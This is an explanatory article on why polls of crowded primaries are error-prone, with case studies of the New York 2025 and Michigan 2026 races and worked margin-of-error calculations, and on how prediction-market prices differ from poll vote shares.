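# Polls in crowded primaries and the use of prediction-market prices in their place

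## What a primary poll measures and what a market price measures

A primary is an election that decides which candidates advance to the general election. In the most common American form, voters choose a party's nominee from several of its politicians. Opinion polls measure each candidate's *vote share*, the percentage of respondents who support that candidate. Prediction markets, online exchanges where people trade bets on future events, produce a price for each candidate, which most readers take as a *win probability*, the percentage chance that the candidate wins. In a race with many candidates, the two figures can differ by fifty points without either being wrong.

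### Why primaries are hard to forecast

States differ on who may vote in a primary, and these rules determine the population that a pollster's sample has to resemble. The federal Election Assistance Commission's guide *Primary Election Types* (2025) counts 22 states that let any voter, or at least any voter without a party, take part in a party's primary. Ten states and the District of Columbia hold closed primaries, which admit only the party's own registered voters. Thirteen states fall somewhere between, and five use other systems, such as putting the candidates of all parties on one ballot. In presidential primaries, voters generally elect delegates rather than the candidates themselves.

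Even with the population fixed, a primary is harder to predict than a general election because every candidate belongs to the same party. In a general election, most people vote for the candidate of the party they prefer, so a pollster who gets the balance of the parties right has most of the answer. Steve Koczela, president of the MassINC Polling Group, pointed out in CommonWealth Beacon in August 2026 that many primary voters would be comfortable with several of the candidates and move between them in large numbers, often late. Many of the candidates are also little known. Courtney Kennedy of the polling firm Ipsos told Desjardins and Anderson of PBS NewsHour that 30 to 40% of voters were undecided in polls a few weeks before Wisconsin's 2026 Democratic primary for governor, and she wondered whether people there knew an election was coming.

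Turnout in primaries is low and varies from one election to the next. About one in five eligible voters takes part in a midterm primary, according to *Open vs. Closed Primaries* (Ferrer, 2026). The Texas Tribune (2026) put turnout in Texas's March 2026 primaries at about 24% of registered voters across both parties, a high for the state's recent midterms. The Democratic primary drew 12%, up from roughly 7% in 2018. A pollster who assumed that Democratic turnout would match 2018 would have planned for little more than half the actual number.

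### What it takes to win

The rest of this section uses an invented race with five candidates. A poll finds Allen at 30%, Baker at 16%, Cruz at 13%, Dunn at 11% and Ellis at 10%, with 20% undecided. Allen's *lead*, her vote share minus Baker's, is 14 percentage points. How much that lead helps her depends on the state.

Allen's lead matters a great deal in most states. Ballotpedia's *Primary election vote requirements by state* lists 41 states where the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Allen can take the nomination there with 30-odd percent of the vote if nobody passes her.

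In much of the South, Allen would need more. Ten states can hold a primary runoff, a second election between the top two candidates when nobody reaches a set share of the vote. That threshold is usually half, though Ballotpedia's *Runoff election* gives lower ones for South Dakota (35%) and North Carolina (30% plus one vote). Where it is 50%, Allen's 14-point lead gets her little more than a place in a runoff against Baker, and the 54% of voters who had backed someone else or nobody must choose between the two. If two-thirds of them go to Baker, Baker wins by 52 to 48. Some of them may not vote again. The average Texas runoff since 1994 has drawn 48% fewer voters than the first round, according to figures in FairVote's *Texas Senate and House races head to costly May runoff elections* (2026). FairVote campaigns to replace runoffs with ranked-choice voting, but the drop is a matter of record.

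Ranked-choice voting, which Maine uses in its primaries, does the work of a runoff with a single ballot. Voters rank the candidates, the candidate with the fewest first choices is eliminated, and each of those ballots goes to the next candidate ranked on it. This repeats until someone has a majority. Allen could lose for the same reason she could lose a runoff, because she may be few voters' second choice even if she is the first choice of many. A poll of first choices alone will not detect this.

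California and Washington use a top-two primary, in which candidates of every party share one ballot and the two with the most votes advance. (Alaska advances four.) In a top-two primary, the important gap is Baker's three-point lead over Cruz. The gap between Allen and Baker hardly matters, because both advance.

Even if a poll is accurate, the same lead can imply different chances of winning the nomination. In Texas, a bet on the nomination depends on both the first round and any runoff, while a March poll of the full field covers only the first round.

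### Polls, public and internal

A pre-election poll asks a sample of voters whom they would support and reports the shares. It measures preferences on the days when the interviews took place. AAPOR (2022), the professional association of American pollsters, called such polls "a snapshot in time" in its review of the 2020 primary polls, and added that preferences can and do change afterwards. Each share also has a margin of error, a range that reflects the role of chance in picking the sample. Allen's 30% in the invented race is not a forecast of her final share of the vote, because the 20% who are undecided will vote for someone or stay at home.

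A *public poll* is one whose results and methods the sponsor, typically a university or a news organisation, releases to everyone. An *internal poll* is one that a campaign or an allied group buys for its own use and can choose to release, which it tends to do when the numbers are flattering. In the last days of the Wisconsin race, the campaign of David Crowley, who went on to win, released an internal poll in which 34% of likely voters were undecided or did not choose a major candidate. Koczela thought the campaign had probably circulated it to draw attention to Crowley's jump in support. Washington Monthly (2026) linked the growing influence of internal polls on coverage to the fact that news organisations now pay for fewer polls of their own.

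When there are several polls, analysts combine them into a *polling average*, often giving more weight to recent, large or well-made surveys. Like a single poll, the average estimates each candidate's vote share, but with less noise.

### How sixty cents becomes sixty percent

Traders in prediction markets buy and sell *event contracts*, which pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. The *market price* is what a contract trades for at a given moment.

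Suppose that two months before the invented primary Rosa buys one "Yes" contract on Allen for 60 cents. Tom takes the other side: he pays 40 cents for a "No" contract, which will pay him the dollar if Allen loses. Between them they have put in exactly one dollar, and one of them will collect it. Rosa stands to gain 40 cents or lose 60. If Allen's true chance of winning is *p*, Rosa's average gain in dollars is

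0.40 × *p* − 0.60 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.60.

That is positive only when *p* is above 60%. Tom's average gain is the same expression with the sign reversed, so it is positive only when *p* is below 60%. At this price, someone who puts Allen's chance at 70% therefore has a reason to buy, and someone who puts it at 50% has a reason to sell. The break-even point is 60%, which is why people read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, gives the same interpretation of a 60-cent contract, but for "liquid" markets, meaning ones with plenty of trading. Fees and traders' appetite for risk can also move the price away from the probability.

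Prediction-market platforms present prices to their visitors as probabilities. On 1 September 2026, Polymarket's *2026 Midterm Elections predictions & odds* displayed a "53% chance" that Democrats would take the Senate, next to a button offering about $190 for a $100 stake. Both figures express the same price. At 53 cents each, $100 buys roughly 189 contracts, and each contract pays a dollar if the Democrats win.

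Three platforms come up repeatedly below. Kalshi, founded in 2018 and based in New York, was the first large prediction-market company to operate under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures and similar contracts. Polymarket, founded in 2020, runs on cryptocurrency and keeps its main exchange offshore, with a separate site for Americans. PredictIt, which is much smaller, opened in 2014 as a research project of Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, with a low cap on each trader's stake.

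Large-scale legal betting on American elections is recent. In 2023 the CFTC barred Kalshi from listing contracts on which party would control Congress. A federal court ruled in 2024 that the agency had exceeded its powers, and in 2025, under new leadership, the agency dropped its appeal. Trading on the exchanges it regulates passed $25 billion that year, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). That proposed rule would exclude election contracts from "gaming", a category the agency can prohibit. The CFTC approved the final version on 4 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). Sports reportedly make up more than 85% of the trading on Kalshi, so total trading volume is a poor guide to how many people have bet on a given primary.

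### Thirty percent and eighty percent

In this version of the five-candidate example, the candidates are running in a plurality state, and there is now a market on the nomination as well as a poll.

| Candidate | Vote share in the poll | Market price |
|---|---|---|
| Allen | 30% | 80 cents |
| Baker | 16% | 9 cents |
| Cruz | 13% | 5 cents |
| Dunn | 11% | 3 cents |
| Ellis | 10% | 3 cents |
| Undecided | 20% | – |

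The poll and the price can both be right. The poll is right if 30% of the people who will vote support Allen this week, and the price is right if candidates in Allen's position would win eight in ten similar races. An 80% chance is plausible for such a lead. The polling analyst Morris (2026) calculated from past primaries for governor and US Senate that a candidate 10 points ahead wins about 70% of the time; in a general election, a candidate with the same lead wins well over 95% of the time.

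Allen's market price can also change while her poll share stays at 30%. If Baker wins over most of the undecided voters and climbs to 28%, Allen's contract should fall to not far above 50 cents. If instead weeks pass and every poll stays the same, her price should drift upwards, because her opponents have less time to catch her. A vote share of 30% is compatible with almost any chance of winning, depending on how the other 70% divides, how much time remains and what the rules are.

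A reader who mistakes Allen's market price of 80 for a vote share will think she is winning in a landslide, when seven in ten voters have not chosen her. Mistaking her poll share of 30 for her chance of winning leads to the opposite error, because she then looks like an underdog when she is the favourite.

Polls and markets also draw on different people. The respondents in a well-conducted poll are a cross-section of the voters in that primary, while traders may live anywhere and don't need to be able to vote in it. Subramaniam Vincent, in *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes*, adds that, unlike polls, markets count dollars rather than people, so a trader with $10,000 on Allen moves the price more than one with $10. He calls it a category error to treat the two percentages as interchangeable.

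A market price can estimate a candidate's vote share or her probability of winning, depending on the contract. If a contract paid one cent for every percentage point of the vote Allen receives, its price would estimate her vote share. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange that the University of Iowa has run since 1988, has long traded contracts on vote share. But most market prices quoted during a primary are for contracts on who wins.

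Specialists in opinion research tend to resist comparing prediction markets with polls. Christopher Wlezien, a political scientist at the University of Texas who describes himself as a big fan of prediction markets, told Undark in *Prediction Markets Aren’t Likely to Replace Polling* that comparing markets with polls means comparing "a forecasting device" with "a preference-registering device". Kennedy, then at the Pew Research Center, said she never uses the markets to understand public opinion.

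Many people who look at a primary poll care more about who will win than about each candidate's vote share, and a market price is a more direct estimate of that. Traders can consider endorsements, money, withdrawals and the runoff rule as well as polls. But they rely heavily on polls, so a price may be based on the least information when polls are few or poor, as they are in many primaries. That is also when people are most tempted to use the price as a substitute. When good polls are plentiful, a price may add something to them, but nobody needs it to replace them. Voters and donors already treat market odds as a proxy for how a candidate is faring, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why polling chaos could create big problems for American politics* (2026).

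## How a primary poll is made and where errors enter

Emerson College Polling's last survey of New York City's Democratic primary for mayor questioned 833 people from 18 to 20 June 2025, ending four days before the vote. Andrew Cuomo, the former governor, had 35%, Zohran Mamdani, a state assemblyman, had 32%, and Brad Lander, the city comptroller, had 13%. Mamdani won, but Emerson still came closer than nearly every other pollster, and it published enough of its method to show where errors can enter a primary poll.

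### The list

Pollsters draw respondents from a *sampling frame*, a list or pool of people. A voter file is a state's record of who has registered and which elections they voted in, but not whom they voted for. Vendors sell copies with phone numbers attached. In random dialling, a computer generates phone numbers, so anyone with a phone may get a call. An opt-in panel consists of people who have signed up to take online surveys. Emerson used a phone list from the vendor Aristotle and added people from an online panel, keeping only panel members whose name and ZIP code matched exactly one New York City voter.

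Frame error arises when the list doesn't match the people who vote. A list of registered voters is a reasonable starting point for a presidential election, when most of them turn out, but most don't vote in primaries. Pollsters therefore favour people who have voted in primaries before, and the Texas Politics Project, a polling group at the University of Texas, warns that new voters are then hard to include "without a fair amount of guesswork". Random dialling would reach new voters, but with turnout near one in five, pollsters would also pay for at least four interviews with nonvoters for every one with a voter.

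The files contain mistakes too. Corwin Smidt, a political scientist at Michigan State University, looked up his own family in the national data that pollsters use for Michigan. His wife, who he knows voted in the Democratic primary, was listed as a Republican voter. His mother, who has voted from the same address for 40 years, was missing. In WKAR's *Why polls got the Michigan Democratic Senate primary so wrong* (2026), he blamed the state's system of 1,500 election clerks, whose records national vendors struggle to combine, and said the vendors fill the gaps with guesses. Another widely used file, from the vendor L2, lacks an age for nearly all of Wisconsin's youngest voters, according to Marquette Law School, which runs a long-standing poll there. A pollster who takes the electorate's age profile directly from that file will underestimate the share of young voters.

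Some surveys barely have a sampling frame. WJR (2026) reported that Michigan campaigns objected in June 2026 to two Mitchell Research polls because the firm had collected answers through an open SurveyMonkey link. An open link gives the pollster much less control over who takes part.

### The call that nobody answers

Emerson texted a survey link to mobile phones and placed automated calls to landlines. Few people respond to these methods or to live callers. The Democratic pollster Adam Carlson told the Washington Examiner, in *Why the polls got it so wrong in two major Democratic primaries* (2026), that pollsters using live callers are lucky to get answers from 0.3% of the people they try. At that rate, 800 interviews take more than 250,000 attempts.

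A low response rate does no harm if the people who answer would vote like the people who don't. If they would vote differently, the poll has nonresponse error, and its size can depend on how the pollster contacts people. *What Was with the Polling in Michigan and Wisconsin?* (2026), a summary of an analysis by Nate Cohn of The New York Times, cites a Times poll of the New York mayoral race in which Mamdani had 70% among people who answered by text and 54% among those who answered by phone.

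Live phone polls did little or no better than online polls in the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries. Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues (2020), in *AAPOR Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polls*, compared 191 polls from the last two weeks before each contest. Live phone polls missed the gap between the top two candidates by 9.5 points on average and online polls by 10.4, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is rough because pollsters used more online surveys late in the season, when the field had narrowed.

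### Who will vote

A pollster next has to decide which respondents are *likely voters*. Some pollsters use records of past voting, and others ask people whether they plan to vote. Both methods work acceptably in a high-turnout November election. In a primary, screening by past voting excludes new voters, and screening by stated intention includes many people who will not vote.

Yale Youth Poll's *We polled New York City. Here's what we found* describes a survey on YouGov's online panel, taken from 17 to 22 June 2025. Of its 645 registered voters, 416 (64%) said they had voted or would vote in the city's Democratic primary. About a million people voted in it, or about 20% of the city's roughly five million registered voters. The 64% is unweighted, and the sample may have leaned Democratic, but many of those 416 people probably did not vote.

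Pollsters also struggle to learn from the last primary. Exit polls, which interview people as they leave the polling place, show who voted in a general election and how they voted, but they are rare in primaries without a presidential contest. When the Texas Politics Project wrote *Poll Findings vs. Election Results*, the most recent exit polls of a Texas primary were from 2008.

### Weighting

Any sample has too many people from some groups and too few from others. Weighting corrects this by counting some answers more than others. If women make up 58% of the expected electorate but 50% of the respondents, each woman's answer counts as 1.16 and each man's as 0.84. Pollsters repeat the adjustment for age, race, education and region until the sample matches its targets on all of them. Emerson's New York targets came from a model of the 2025 electorate and included how people recalled voting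 in 2021.

Weighting can go wrong if the targets describe the wrong electorate or if the traits have little to do with the vote. The second problem is far bigger in a primary, where getting the balance of the parties right does nothing to separate the candidates. Support depends more on ideology and on who seems electable, as Morris (2026) explains in *Why polling primary elections is so hard*, but there is no official count of how many primary voters are "very liberal". In *I re-analyzed the raw data from Wisconsin's primary polls*, Morris (2026) added a target for ideology to one poll that he had already weighted by party and demographics, and the gap between the leading candidates moved by about 11 points.

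### The question

A primary poll asks respondents to choose from a list of candidates from the same party, many of whom they have never heard of. The order of the names and the choice of which to include can both affect the answer. Mallory McMorrow dropped out of Michigan's 2026 Senate primary but stayed on the ballot and received 4% of the vote. The last Emerson poll of that race left about 1% for anyone other than the two remaining candidates and "undecided". Researchers call errors that come from the questionnaire measurement error.

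Pollsters must also decide whether to press undecided people for an answer. Emerson College Polling's *John James Leads Perry Johnson in GOP Governor Primary* (2026) reports the results both ways. In Michigan's Republican primary for governor, James led Johnson 40% to 32%, with 17% undecided. When undecided voters were asked which way they leaned, James's lead grew from 8 points to 15, at 48% to 33%, among the same respondents. In a general election with few undecided voters, the same follow-up would hardly matter.

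New York's primary uses ranked-choice voting, so Emerson also asked people to rank up to five candidates and simulated the count. With four candidates left, Cuomo had 37.8%, Mamdani 35.0%, Lander 16.2% and Adrienne Adams, the speaker of the city council, 11.0%. After Adams was eliminated, Cuomo had 40.5%, Mamdani 39.4% and Lander 20.1%. Cuomo led every round until the last, when Lander's elimination put Mamdani ahead by 51.8% to 48.2%.

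The simulation uses the same sample, so it contains every earlier error. It also adds a new one, because the outcome depended on the lower rankings of Lander's remaining supporters, who numbered about 150. Because some respondents had ranked neither finalist, the number of usable ballots fell from 800 to 729 by the final round. In the same week, the Yale poll's simulation showed Cuomo winning by 57 to 43.

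### Voters who change their minds

Primary voters switch easily between candidates of the same party, and some have a reason to leave their favourite. In the invented race, Baker has 16%, Dunn 11% and Ellis 10%, all well behind Allen. A Dunn supporter who dislikes Allen can see that Dunn is unlikely to win and that Baker might. If half of Dunn's and Ellis's supporters switch to Baker for this reason, Baker climbs to about 26% before any undecided voter chooses. Voters learn from the poll that Dunn is far behind, so publishing an accurate poll can help make it out of date. Ranked-choice voting removes most of the motive to switch, since a voter can put Dunn first and Baker second.

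Voters may also abandon a candidate they fear would lose in November. In July 2026, 80% of Wisconsin's Democratic primary voters said it was extremely or very important to nominate someone who could beat the Republican, according to Marquette Law School's *A Look at 2026 Primary Polling in Wisconsin* (2026).

The 2020 presidential primaries show how much late changes in a race can add to polling error. Three days before South Carolina voted, Congressman James Clyburn endorsed Joe Biden. Pete Buttigieg and Amy Klobuchar then dropped out and backed Biden on the eve of Super Tuesday, when 14 states voted. Clinton and colleagues found that polls missed the gap between the top two candidates by an average of 16.8 points in South Carolina and 12.7 in the Super Tuesday states, against 7.0 everywhere else. In New Hampshire, polls from two weeks before the vote had nearly three times the error of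 polls from the last week.

In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018) found that the error of state polls in general elections differed little between one month and one week before the vote. This suggests that late changes of mind explain little of the error in those polls, though they can account for the largest part of it in a primary.

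### How large the total error is

All these mistakes, from the list to the question, are called *non-sampling error*. A larger sample does not remove them, and the reported margin of error usually leaves them out.

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues measured the effect of these errors by comparing 4,221 polls with election results. The polls came from the last three weeks of 608 state-level general elections for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. The typical (root-mean-square) error in the Republican's share of the two-party vote was 3.5 points, about twice what the reported margins of error implied. An error of 3.5 points in one candidate's share is an error of 7 points in the lead, because the opponent's share is off by the same amount in the other direction.

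Their statistical model treats each poll as the true result plus an error shared by every poll of that race and an error specific to that poll. The shared error averaged about 2 points. Pollsters have trouble reaching the same people and use similar rules for likely voters, so their polls tend to err in the same direction, and averaging them does not reduce the shared error. Intervals that should have contained the result 95% of the time did so for 73% of Senate polls, 74% of polls for governor and 88% of presidential polls.

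Aditya Kotak and Don Moore, of the University of California, Berkeley, ran a similar check that included some primaries. Their university's announcement, *Election polls are 95% confident but only 60% accurate, study finds* (2020), describes their analysis of 1,400 polls from 11 election cycles, covering the general elections of 2008, 2012 and 2016 and presidential primaries in Iowa and New Hampshire. In the final week before an election, a candidate's actual vote share fell within the poll's stated margin of error 60% of the time. Ten weeks before, it did so about half the time. Even in the last week, pollsters would have had to double their margins to reach 95%.

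In a supplement to the published paper, Kotak and Moore (2022) found no significant difference in poll accuracy between primaries and general elections (*p* = 0.11). However, their scoring method favors crowded fields. It counts a candidate who polls at 3% and finishes at 5% as a success, and a big primary has several such candidates. Studies of the gap between the top two candidates find a large difference between primaries and general elections.

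538's *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump* (2024) reports that general-election polls in competitive states missed the lead by an average of 2.94 points. Presidential-primary polls have missed by 9.3 points since 2000, and by 9.7 in 2024, according to the forecaster Nate Silver's figures, quoted by Political Wire. Polls of primaries for the Senate and for governor have the worst record. For 50+1's *Do we really know who's leading the Texas Senate races?* (2026), Morris and his colleague Mary Radcliffe studied 34 of these primaries from 2014, 2016 and 2024, each with at least two polls in the last three weeks.

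| Contests | Polls | Average miss on the lead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General election, 2024, competitive states | Single polls, last three weeks | 2.9 points | 538 |
| Presidential primaries since 2000 | Single polls | 9.3 points | Political Wire |
| Democratic presidential primaries, 2020 | 191 single polls, last two weeks | 10.0 points | Clinton and colleagues |
| Senate and governor primaries, 2014, 2016 and 2024 | Polling averages in 34 races, last three weeks | 13.0 points | 50+1 |

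The 13-point figure is the error of polling averages, which already cancel out some of the chance variation between samples. Morris, in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, analysed 10,443 general-election polls from 1998 to 2025 and found that only one in twenty missed by more than about 13 points. A miss of that size is therefore unusual in a general election but ordinary in a Senate primary. Misses of about 20 points happen in roughly one primary in ten, by Morris's count.

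Some of these misses don't matter to readers who only want to know the winner. In Nevada's 2024 Republican Senate primary, Sam Brown led the polls by 18 points and won by 45, presumably because most undecided voters chose him. But when polls put the top two candidates within 10 points of each other, the leader lost two times in ten.

### New York, June 2025

The final polling average in New York had Cuomo at 36.4% of first choices and Mamdani at 28.6%, according to The Democratic Strategist's *Why the Polls Missed Mamdani's Surge* (2025). Yale Daily News noted that Mamdani led the first round in only one of 32 polls that The New York Times tracked, a Public Policy Polling survey.

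| | Cuomo, first choice | Mamdani, first choice | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling average | 36.4% | 28.6% | – |
| Yale Youth Poll, 17–22 June | 38% | 28% | Cuomo 57–43 |
| Emerson, 18–20 June | 35% | 32% | Mamdani 52–48 |
| Result | 36% | 44% | Mamdani 56–44 |

The average was almost exactly right about Cuomo and about 15 points too low for Mamdani.

Mamdani was rising before the election, but at the pace the polls showed, his rise explains only part of the gap. He had stood at 1% in February, and Emerson had him gaining ten points between late May and its final poll. At that pace, about 0.4 points a day, he would have gained two more by election day. Even with all of the 4% who were undecided, he would have reached only 38%, well short of 44%. His rise would have had to speed up sharply in the last few days to account for the rest.

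There is better evidence that pollsters misjudged who would vote. Among people in Emerson's sample who had already voted early, Mamdani led by 41 to 31, not far from his actual lead of seven or eight points. These people could no longer change their minds or fail to turn out. Among those who had yet to vote, Cuomo led by 36 to 31. Early voters are a small and unusual group, so this is not proof, but it suggests that the error lay in judging who else would vote and how. 50+1 says that people's choice in this primary was closely tied to whether they had voted before. In such a race, a likely-voter rule that relies on past turnout undercounts one candidate's supporters.

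The weights may also have hidden a shortage of young Black voters, since a sample can contain the right number of Black voters and the right number of young voters but too few who are both. Change Research's *Three graphs that sum up the NYC primary race* (2025), based on a survey of 1,136 primary voters from 23 to 27 June, found that discussion of Black voters' support for Cuomo had overlooked differences by age.

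Nonresponse of the kind that Cohn found in text polls cannot explain the miss. It would have made Mamdani look too strong.

### Michigan, August 2026

Michigan's polls erred in the opposite direction. Abdul El-Sayed, a progressive physician, beat Haley Stevens, a moderate member of Congress, by 48.5% to 47.5% with more than 95% of ballots counted (Wheeler, *Everyone Is Mad At Pollsters Again After Botch In Michigan*). The last seven polls that The New York Times tracked had put El-Sayed ahead by 10 to 19 points (Silver, *What to make of Michigan*). The final Emerson poll, on 26 and 27 July, had him ahead 54% to 39% among 700 likely voters.

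The polls had disagreed in the spring. In early May, Mitchell Research had El-Sayed ahead of Stevens by 28% to 18%, according to Townhall (2026). The Michigan firm Glengariff Group had Stevens first, by 25% to 23%, as the Miami Herald (2026) reported. More than a third of voters were undecided in both polls.

Pollsters and political scientists have offered three main explanations. Smidt argued that many pollsters had modelled an electorate unlike any that Michigan had seen. Steve Mitchell of Mitchell Research, whose own poll missed, told the Washington Examiner that turnout was about 40% higher than in any earlier statewide Democratic primary. He also said that a small mistake about voters' ages could have a large effect because the candidates' support differed so much by age.

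Emerson's figures allow a check on that. El-Sayed led by 42 points among voters under 50 and by 12 among those in their fifties, and trailed by 14 among those over 60. His overall lead of 15 implies that under-50s were roughly 45% of the weighted sample. Changing the ages alone would bring the lead down to one point only if under-50s were about 20% of voters and over-60s about 65%, which would mean the poll had made a very large error about age. Carlson, who also polled the race, weighted his own sample to the most Stevens-friendly electorate he could imagine, and El-Sayed still led by double digits.

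Carlson concluded that the error came from who responded within each demographic group. His sample had enough rural white voters without a college degree, but those who took his survey favored El-Sayed much more than those who voted, and demographic weighting can't correct that. Courtney Kennedy of Ipsos told Desjardins and Anderson that most Michigan pollsters had used cheap text-to-web surveys, which reached engaged young progressives but struggled to reach moderates, while a more rigorous phone poll did significantly better. She may have meant an earlier Glengariff poll that showed Stevens ahead by 7, which was closer to the result than most others but still off by 8 points. Carlson had also suspected that texting was the problem until a live-caller poll in Wisconsin badly underestimated the winner too.

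The remaining explanation is a late swing to Stevens, to which two events may have contributed. Governor Gretchen Whitmer endorsed her at the end of July, and a week before the vote, Glengariff published a general-election poll in which El-Sayed lost to the Republican by 10 points and Stevens narrowly won. Undecided voters alone could not have closed the gap. Emerson's poll found only 6% undecided, and if all of them had gone to Stevens, El-Sayed would still have won by nine points. About one voter in thirteen would have had to switch from El-Sayed to Stevens in eight days. That is possible in a primary, but no neutral pollster surveyed the race in the final days to measure it.

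Of the three explanations, unrepresentative respondents within each group have the strongest support, because Carlson tested the main alternative and it failed. The late swing probably added to the miss, but it is hard to say by how much, since reaching the wrong moderates and stopping a poll too early produce the same error. Talking Points Memo's *About Last Night Michigan Edition* (2026) argued that the race had probably been much closer all along than the polls showed. Weak pollsters alone can't explain the miss, because Semafor's *An inconclusive Tuesday in Michigan and beyond* (2026) reported that the campaigns' private polls were wrong in the same direction.

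Morris found that left-leaning candidates have historically done no better or worse against their primary polls than anyone else. A primary poll may be off by 13 points, but a reader can't tell in whose favour. Subtracting several points from any progressive with a lead, a tempting correction after Michigan, would have made the polls in New York less accurate.

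## What one small sample can show in a field of many candidates

Even if Michigan's pollsters had reached the right people and nobody had changed their mind, their polls would not have matched the result exactly. Each firm questioned a few hundred voters, and a different few hundred would have given slightly different answers. The margin of error measures this variation, which is called *sampling error*. It matters more in a crowded primary than in most elections because samples are often small and several candidates may be within a few points of each other.

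The calculations below use a new hypothetical race with eight candidates. A pollster interviews 400 likely voters and finds Fox at 24%, Grant at 21%, Hale at 15% and Ivey at 10%. Four minor candidates share 5%, and 25% of voters are undecided.

### The margin for a share and the margin for a lead

Give each respondent a score of 1 for supporting Fox and 0 otherwise. The average score is Fox's share, *p*. Squaring a 1 or a 0 changes nothing, so the average squared score is also *p*. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which makes it *p* − *p*², or *p*(1 − *p*). With *n* respondents drawn at random, the variance of the average is that figure divided by *n*, and its square root is the standard error. About 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, which gives

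margin for one share = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

For Fox this is 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 400), or 4.2 points. Her true support is probably between 20% and 28%.

Pollsters usually print a single margin of error for the whole survey, calculated for a share of 50%, where the margin is largest. For 400 interviews, that margin is 4.9 points. It is slightly too wide for Fox and far too wide for a candidate at 2%, whose margin is 1.4 points.

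Many readers compare Fox's 3-point lead with the headline margin, but that margin describes one share, and a lead depends on two. The errors in the two shares also tend to go in opposite directions, since an extra Fox supporter in the sample takes a place that a Grant supporter might have filled. To allow for this, score each respondent +1 for Fox, −1 for Grant and 0 for anything else. The average score is now the lead, *p*₁ − *p*₂. The average squared score is *p*₁ + *p*₂, because +1 and −1 both square to 1. The same steps as before then give

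margin for a lead = 1.96 × √( (*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²) / *n* ).

The 95% margin of error on Fox's 3-point lead over Grant is 1.96 × √((0.45 − 0.0009) / 400), or 6.6 points. The poll is therefore compatible with anything from a 4-point lead for Grant to a 10-point lead for Fox.

A common rule of thumb is to double the headline margin of error, which here would give 9.8 points. Doubling is right when two candidates split the whole vote evenly, but it overstates the uncertainty of a lead in a crowded field, where more than half the respondents support neither of the top two.

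### How likely the leader is to be ahead

A lead smaller than its margin of error is still some evidence that the candidate is ahead. Fox's 3-point lead over Grant is 0.9 standard errors above zero, so for someone who knows nothing else about the race, there is about an 81% chance that she was truly ahead of him on the days of the interviews. This is different from her chance of winning the primary.

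The pollster would need about 1,900 interviews (1.96² × 0.4491 / 0.03²) for a 3-point lead to exceed its margin of error. That is nearly five times as many as in the example, and few people will pay for a sample that large in a House primary.

The order of the lower places is somewhat more certain in this example. Grant is 6 points ahead of Hale, and Hale is 5 ahead of Ivey, and each lead has about a 98% chance of being in the right direction. The chance that all four candidates are in the right order is about 77%.

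### What weighting does to the margin

These formulas assume a simple random sample in which every answer counts equally. Pollsters weight their samples, and uneven weights make the results less stable, because a few heavily weighted people can move the total. The *design effect* is the factor by which this raises the variance. A standard approximation, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, is

design effect = *n* × (sum of the squared weights) / (sum of the weights)².

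The weights in the earlier example, 1.16 for each woman and 0.84 for each man, give a design effect of only 1.03. A design effect of 1.5 would require weights such as 1.71 for half the sample and 0.29 for the other half. Adjusting for many traits at once can produce weights that uneven.

With a design effect of 1.5, the 400 interviews give only as much precision as a simple random sample of about 267. Every margin of error grows by a factor of the square root of 1.5, or 22%, to 5.1 points for Fox's share and 8.0 points for her lead. The chance that she is truly ahead falls to 77%, and the chance that all four candidates are in the right order falls to about two in three. The pollster would need about 2,900 interviews, rather than 1,900, for the lead to exceed its margin of error.

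Printed margins of error often leave out the effect of weighting. Emerson College Polling weighted a May 2026 poll of a Manhattan congressional primary by six traits, but reported a margin of 4.8 points for 425 interviews, which is what the formula gives for an unweighted random sample. Tavern Research polled the same primary that week and reported 4.1 points for 910 interviews, where the formula gives 3.2, implying a design effect of about 1.6.

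### Undecided voters and subgroups

The formulas treat "undecided" as one more answer, but it isn't on the ballot. If the 25% who are undecided all vote for either Fox or Grant, Grant needs 56% of them to overtake Fox. If only half of them do, he needs 62% of that half.

Suppose, for illustration, that all the undecided voters choose between Fox and Grant, and that about two times in three neither candidate wins more than 60% of them. Their choices then add a standard error of 5 points to the lead, on top of the 3.35 points from sampling. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is about 6.0 points, and Fox's chance of finishing ahead of Grant is 69%. A larger sample would help little. Even if the pollster interviewed every voter in the district, the 5 points would remain, and Fox's chance would be only 73%.

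Pollsters sometimes drop undecided respondents and recalculate the percentages. Fox would then lead Grant 32% to 28%. Her lead would look bigger, but it would rest on 300 people rather than 400, and the chance that she is truly ahead would still be 81%.

Subgroup figures come from even smaller samples. In a poll of 400, a lead like Fox's has a margin of error of 9.3 points among the 200 women and 21 points among 40 people in one age group. Published tables also split the sample in many ways. If a pollster makes 20 comparisons between groups that do not differ, on average one will look significant by chance.

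### Polls as a ticket to the debate

Some debate organisers use polls to decide whom to invite, and they often set the threshold near the bottom of the field, where one or two respondents can determine whether a candidate qualifies. Suppose the organisers require 3% and accept rounded figures. In a poll of 400, ten supporters are enough, because 2.5% rounds up to 3%. A candidate whose true support is 2% will have eight supporters on average, but she will have ten or more about 28% of the time. A candidate whose true support is 3% will fail to qualify about one time in four.

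A rule that requires several qualifying polls helps the stronger candidate without reliably keeping out the weaker one. If a candidate must reach 3% in at least three of eight such polls, someone truly at 3% gets in more than 99% of the time. The candidate at 2% has eight attempts, each with a 28% chance of success, and her chance of at least three successes is

1 − 0.72⁸ − 8 × 0.28 × 0.72⁷ − 28 × 0.28² × 0.72⁶ ≈ 0.40.

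If there are sixteen polls and the candidate still needs to reach 3% in only three of them, her chance of being admitted rises to 87%, though her support has not changed. If organisers instead applied the 3% threshold to the average of the eight polls, they would admit her only about 3% of the time.

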